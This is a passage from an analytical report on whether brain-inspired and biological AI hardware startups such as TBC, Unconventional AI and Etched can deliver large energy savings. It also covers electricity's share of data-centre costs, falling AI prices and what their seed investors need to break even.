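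This supports the claim that neurons learn from little data, but the algorithms were at a serious disadvantage. One version received only the difference between two successive images of the game, which Khajehnejad and colleagues admit noticeably hurt its performance. Another received only the changes in the positions of the ball and paddle, so it had little information about where either one was. Seventy rallies is also very little practice for algorithms that can play thousands of games on an ordinary computer. A more useful comparison would show how many rallies a well-designed algorithm needs to match the neurons. Khajehnejad and colleagues did not compare energy use.

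### Is the brain billions of times more efficient?

TBC's chief executive, Alex Ksendzovsky, told Garfinkle that the brain is "billions of times more efficient" than silicon. If that were literally true, matching one 20-watt brain would take at least 20 gigawatts of chips. At the H100's peak efficiency, chips drawing that much power would perform about 10²³ operations a second, which is 100 million times what Carlsmith estimates is probably enough to match the brain.

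It also seems to be more than physics allows. If each of those operations erased even one bit, the Landauer limit means the brain would need about 16 times as much power as it has. The brain's advantage is largest in learning, and even there it was about 88,000-fold over Grok 4.

TBC's lead investor makes a smaller claim that is also too large. Schechter (2026), in *The Biological Computing Company raises $25M Seed*, writes that the brain is a million times more efficient. But he also says that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need 120,000 watts to do the same, which is a 6,000-fold difference. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the difference would be sixfold.

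A dish of neurons also needs equipment to keep it alive and record its activity, and that equipment uses power. If its cells use as much energy as those in a human brain, a culture of a million neurons runs on about 0.2 milliwatts. But the cells have to stay warm and need fresh nutrients, often supplied by a pump, and DishBrain's electronics took about 20 million voltage readings a second. Neither Cortical Labs nor TBC seems to have published how much power its whole system uses. If the incubator, pump and electronics drew only 10 watts, they would use more than 40,000 times as much power as the neurons. An ordinary program could play DishBrain's game far better on a chip that uses a fraction of a watt.

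Defenders can reply that research equipment is wasteful and that many cultures could share an incubator. But equipment that draws 10 watts would have to support about 43 billion neurons, half as many as in a human brain, before the cells used as much energy as the equipment. Packing the neurons into thick tissue would save space, but cells deep inside would need something like blood vessels to supply oxygen.

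### Can living computers scale?

Cells are hard to manufacture consistently. One type of human neuron in the DishBrain experiments took 73 days to develop synchronised bursts of activity, though neurons produced by another method took two to three weeks. Neurons settle in different places in each dish, and Kagan and colleagues found that cultures with very uneven activity played no better than the controls. Researchers can keep cultures alive for months, but nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, as an AI company can copy a trained model.

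TBC currently avoids these problems by selling software. It uses its neurons' responses to images or video to build adapters, which are small add-ons for conventional AI models. Schechter says the first product makes video models 23 times more efficient, but he doesn't say what they were compared with or whether efficiency means energy, speed or something else. TBC could test whether the neurons matter by replacing their responses with those of a simulated random network. If the adapters worked just as well, TBC wouldn't need the neurons.

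The company's timetable for putting living neurons into data centres is unclear. It plans to launch hybrid clusters of neurons and silicon in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup The Biological Computing Co. raises $25M* (2026). But in the same week, Ksendzovsky told Garfinkle that living neurons were five to ten years away from data centres, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. The 2027 clusters may do something more modest. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the idea is compelling but that TBC still has to prove it can support the kinds of AI people use today.

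## Would a more efficient system repay its investors?

Eliminating an AI data centre's electricity bill would cut its costs by only about 7%. Efficiency is worth several times more where operators cannot get enough power, but that premium may not last. Unconventional AI's seed investors need roughly an 18% chance of a $50 billion outcome to break even on average, and a much higher chance to earn a good return.

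### How much of AI's cost is electricity?

An H100 drawing its full 700 watts for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents each, the price Epoch AI uses for US data centres, that electricity costs $2,560. The chip sold for about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so electricity makes up about 9% of their combined cost.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's peak power use is 2.44 times that of its GPUs alone, because cooling and supporting equipment also draw power. That would raise the electricity bill to about $6,200, but a fair calculation must then include the price of the extra equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the price of a complete rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at about $4 million and its power draw at 142 kilowatts. If cooling and losses add 20%, five years of electricity at full load costs about $620,000.

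Epoch AI uses a more complete model to estimate that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including servers, buildings, staff and taxes. The equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and cooling and losses add 14% to its electricity use, so the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| What the sum covers | Other costs | Electricity | Electricity's share |
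|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 for five years, without cooling | $26,000 | $2,560 | 9% |
| A GB300 rack for five years, with cooling | $4 million | $620,000 | 13% |
| A whole data centre for one year | $7.9 billion | $590 million | 7% |

Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar figure. In *Dylan Patel*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and that doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50. This implies that electricity is about 7% of the current cost.

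Most of the possible saving comes from the first tenfold improvement in energy efficiency. Chips that used a tenth of the energy would save the data centre about $530 million a year, and chips that used a thousandth would save about $590 million. Going from tenfold to thousandfold, which may be the hardest part of Unconventional AI's goal, would save less than another 1% of total costs. Getting 10% more work out of every chip, as Asher Spector of Flapping Airplanes suggested, would cut the cost of each answer by 9%, more than free electricity would.

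Efficient chips would also need smaller buildings, fewer substations and less cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, including $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. Spread over time at Epoch AI's rates, the building and power supply cost about $340 million a year, the computing equipment $1.3 billion and electricity about $100 million. Even chips that needed no building and no power would therefore save only about a quarter of the total annual cost.

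The whole industry's electricity bill is also fairly small. Our World in Data cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres use around 485 terawatt-hours a year, about a third of it in centres focused on AI. At Epoch AI's US electricity price, that third would cost $13.5 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

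These sums may be too low in some places. *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026) cites supply-chain companies that say most cost models count the electricity a data centre buys but leave out the cost of new power plants and transmission lines. If the price of electricity doubled, electricity's share of Epoch AI's total would rise to 13%.

### What is a watt worth when power is scarce?

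Efficiency is worth more than the savings on the power bill if an operator cannot get more power. Suppose a site is limited to one gigawatt. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would let the operator sell twice as much computing, and Patel's interview puts the rent for a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. If the extra computing had the same non-electricity costs as the original, it would cost $7.9 billion, leaving a gain of $2.1 billion to $5.1 billion. The real gain would be larger because the building is already there. Using the same chips to halve the power bill would save only about $300 million, so the efficiency could be worth 7 to 17 times as much when power is scarce.

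There is good evidence that power was scarce in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI's growth depends as much on access to power, transmission and suitable sites as on better models and chips. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connections has driven AI companies to generate power on site, usually with gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. Developers may never build many of these plants, but their planned capacity is almost six times the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI gives as the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025.

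At least one chip company, Velaura, licenses its low-power designs for a royalty that depends on how much power the customer saves, according to Dina (2026) in *Velaura raises $110mn to sell AI chips that cut the power bill*. Its royalties should eventually give outsiders a better idea of what customers will pay for efficiency.

But the planned gas plants also suggest a limit on that price. Patel says operators can afford on-site generators that cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of the most efficient gas plants. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity costs $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the $41 billion Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a one-gigawatt AI campus. An operator that can get generators and permits won't pay much more than $3.5 billion for chips that free up a gigawatt.

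The power shortage may therefore be mostly a delay, and the delay can be short. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines. Patel thinks the United States can keep adding power and that the supply of chipmaking machines will be the main constraint by 2030. If he is right, the power shortage could ease before Unconventional AI has much to sell. A shortage of chipmaking machines might still help the company if its designs worked well on older production lines, which do not need the newest machines.

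A power shortage alone cannot justify a thousandfold saving either. If chips were a thousand times as efficient but cost the same per unit of computation, an operator would have to spend $7.9 trillion a year to fill a one-gigawatt site with them. A tenfold gain would still require $79 billion a year. After the first few doublings in efficiency, the operator would run out of money before it ran out of power. The new chips would then have to be cheaper to buy as well as to run, which could be difficult for oscillator chips if their wiring takes up a lot of silicon.

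### How quickly is ordinary AI getting cheaper?

A new chip also has to beat whatever is on sale when it arrives. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in about 2.7 years, a little over half the time Unconventional AI has given itself to reach its thousandfold energy saving.

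One of their examples is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. It fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

How fast the cost of AI performance falls depends on what one measures and when. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a thousandfold fall would take about 4.5 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two mathematics tests that range from 3.2-fold to 24.5-fold a year. Prices can also fall because AI companies accept lower profits, so a lower price does not necessarily mean that the technology has improved.

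Only part of the 13-fold annual fall threatens a new chip. Computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. That leaves a factor of about 8.7 a year (13 ÷ 1.49) for everything else, including smaller models, better training, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

A new chip can share in many of these other gains if it runs the same models as a GPU. If developers get the same score from a model a tenth of the size, both chips need about a tenth of the computation and the new chip keeps its lead. But an oscillator chip that cannot run transformers gains nothing from a better transformer unless its designers find an equivalent improvement.

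The table shows how a thousandfold cost advantage would change over five years if both trends continued. For simplicity, it counts all gains that do not come from chips as software gains.

| Share of software gains the new chip inherits | Position after five years |
|---|---|
| All (8.7-fold a year) | New chip still 136 times cheaper |
| Half (about 3-fold a year) | Ordinary AI 1.6 times cheaper |
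| None | Ordinary AI about 370 times cheaper |

Five more years of 13-fold falls is a bold assumption, but the table shows why compatibility matters so much. The table also overstates the new chip's advantage, because a thousandfold energy saving would not make a chip a thousand times cheaper to own.

A smaller lead would not last long even with full compatibility. Ordinary AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, or 5.4 times as efficient over five years. An analogue system might use roughly a tenth of the energy of today's chips once its ordinary electronics are counted, but after five years that tenfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold.

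Startups could get some help from a slowdown in ordinary chips. Part of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. But designers of conventional chips are getting better at moving data, the weakness that many brain-inspired chips address. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which takes memory and communication between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

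### Etched and the cost of new software

Etched, founded in 2022, is a useful comparison because it also sells efficiency but uses conventional digital chips. Its first chip design worked on the first attempt using a standard manufacturing process, according to The Next Web (2026). By the end of June 2026, its systems were running existing models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Etched can therefore benefit from most improvements in those models without inventing its own versions.

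Kleiner Perkins, one of Etched's investors, says the rack that Jane Street received in July is already doing production work. Etched credits part of its performance to running chips at low voltage, which it says lets them do more computing with the same power, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). Etched does not seem to have published a figure for energy per token. In *From Zero to One* (2026), it quotes praise from Jane Street, which is both a customer and its lead investor.

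The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* reports that Etched was worth $5 billion in December 2025. Investors valued Unconventional AI at a similar $4.5 billion that month. By August, Etched's valuation had quadrupled. This is one example, chosen with hindsight, but it shows that investors could bet on efficient AI without also betting on new physics.

Even a conventional chip needs a lot of new software. Engineers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a particular chip, as well as tools to manage thousands of chips at once. Etched says it still has to build software for its fleet and AI agents that improve kernels. Such agents could make the work much cheaper for both Etched and its competitors.

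Nvidia's lead suggests that better performance per dollar is not enough to win customers. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, yet Nvidia's three main chip families took about 80% of the spending that Epoch tracks. Customers' familiarity with Nvidia's software probably explains some of this. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Epoch uses Google's own cost for the TPU but the price customers paid for the GB300. Google had also mostly kept its chips for its own data centres.

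Ordinary AI programs do not specify how strongly oscillators should pull on one another, so the designers of an oscillator chip have to develop models worth running, training methods and ways to find errors, as well as new kernels. If this took 200 engineers three years at $400,000 each per year, it would cost $240 million, about half of Unconventional AI's seed round. The company plans to sell the output of its systems over the network, which would spare customers from rewriting their software, but Unconventional AI would have to pay for that work itself.

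### The investor's sum

The $475 million bought 10.6% of Unconventional AI if the $4.5 billion valuation includes the new money, or 9.5% if it does not. Later rounds will reduce that share. If the company sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each of three later rounds, each existing shareholder will keep about half of their original percentage (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

With the first figure, that leaves 5.3%. If the company then sells for $50 billion, the seed investors get $2.6 billion. If they get nothing in every other case, they need an 18% chance of the $50 billion sale to break even on average. The size of the investment cancels out, so the sum simplifies to

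chance needed = valuation at investment / (fraction of the stake kept × final value)

or 4.5 / (0.5 × 50) in this case.

Investors cannot use this money for years, so breaking even is a low standard. Growth of 15% a year for seven years would multiply their money by 2.66. To match that return, the chance of success has to be 2.66 times the chance needed to break even. The table varies the assumptions and includes Etched's August valuation as one possible final value.

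| Final value | Fraction of stake kept | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 15% a year over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 billion | Half | 43% | Impossible |
| $50 billion | A quarter | 36% | 96% |
| $50 billion | Half | 18% | 48% |
| $50 billion | Three-quarters | 12% | 32% |
| $100 billion | Half | 9% | 24% |

If Unconventional AI took seven years to become as valuable as Etched, the company would be a remarkable success, but its seed investors would earn a poor return. To justify their investment, they need a small chance that the company becomes worth much more than that.

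If each of the investment thesis's five premises has a 70% chance of being true, as the first section assumed for illustration, the thesis has a 17% chance overall. That is almost enough for investors to break even at $50 billion. A return of 15% a year would require a chance of about 86% for each premise, which seems far too high for a company that had not built an oscillator chip when it released its first model.

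If investors keep half their stake and the company reaches a final value of $50 billion, the same formula shows that Flourish's investors need a 10% chance of that outcome to break even. Those who bought into Flapping Airplanes in January 2026 need a 6% chance, and those who bought in October at the reported $6 billion need 24%. The October investors should have had much better evidence than the January investors to accept that price, but Flapping Airplanes had published no measurement of data efficiency.

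A final value of $50 billion isn't absurd if the technology works. At 20 times annual profit, it requires $2.5 billion of profit a year. Suppose Unconventional AI's chips cost the same as ordinary ones, eliminated nearly all the electricity bill and let the company keep half the saving. It would earn about $295 million a year for each gigawatt of ordinary computing it replaced, so it would need to replace about 8.5 gigawatts. That is more than a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, but less than 5% of the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the United States will complete by 2032. The company would need to replace fewer gigawatts if it also earned a normal profit on the chips themselves.

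### What if the technology fails or the market falls?

Venture investors can recover some money from a failed company because they usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees get anything. If Unconventional AI sold for $400 million, roughly what Intel paid for Rao's earlier company Nervana, a 10.6% stake in common shares would be worth $42 million. With preferred shares and no later investors ahead of them, the seed investors could get back most of their $475 million.

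If the investors recover half their money whenever the main plan fails, they need only about a 10% chance of the $50 billion outcome to break even, instead of 18%. That money might come from a buyer who wants the company's patents or engineers. But later investors often get paid first, and a company that has spent years on a failed idea may have little left to sell.

The stock market's fall in late 2026 has the opposite effect. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). If Unconventional AI's final value fell by the same proportion, from $50 billion to $37.5 billion, the break-even chance would rise from 18% to 24%. But a sale might be many years away, and prices could recover or fall further before then.

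The most likely buyers also have less cash to spare. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent over $400 billion on capital investments, about four times their 2020 total of $97 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that spending will pass that level in the third quarter. These companies increasingly depend on lenders, who may be reluctant to finance an unproven kind of chip. Unconventional AI's large seed round gives it some protection, since it can keep working through a bad year without raising more money.

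### Would AI use less electricity?

More efficient chips might not reduce AI's total electricity use, because people may respond by using more AI. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

If each answer needs a tenth of the energy, total energy use falls unless people ask for more than ten times as many answers. A chip that saved only electricity would lower the cost of an answer by about 6%, and such a small price cut seems unlikely to multiply demand tenfold. So when power is plentiful, most of the energy saving should remain.

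When power is scarce, operators have a strong reason to use all the power their grid connections can supply. A one-gigawatt site with more efficient chips would still draw about a gigawatt but produce more. Power use can also stay level if the new chips are much cheaper to buy, since operators can afford many more of them.

The energy efficiency of conventional AI chips has improved at about the same rate as their performance per dollar, so each dollar spent on them still adds roughly as many watts as before, according to Epoch AI, and total power use rises with spending. Efficiency grows by 40% a year, but the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Stout, a consultancy, cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that US data centres will use between 521 and 843 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 176 in 2023.

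A tenfold cut in watts per dollar could hold back this growth for a while. Capital spending by Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies is on course to grow about eightfold in six years. If AI spending kept growing at that pace and every new data centre used the efficient chips, the growth would cancel a tenfold cut in between six and seven years. A single startup would have a much smaller effect. If Unconventional AI replaced 8.5 of the 183 gigawatts planned in the United States, enough to support the $50 billion valuation above, it would reduce that total by less than 5%, even if its chips used almost no power.
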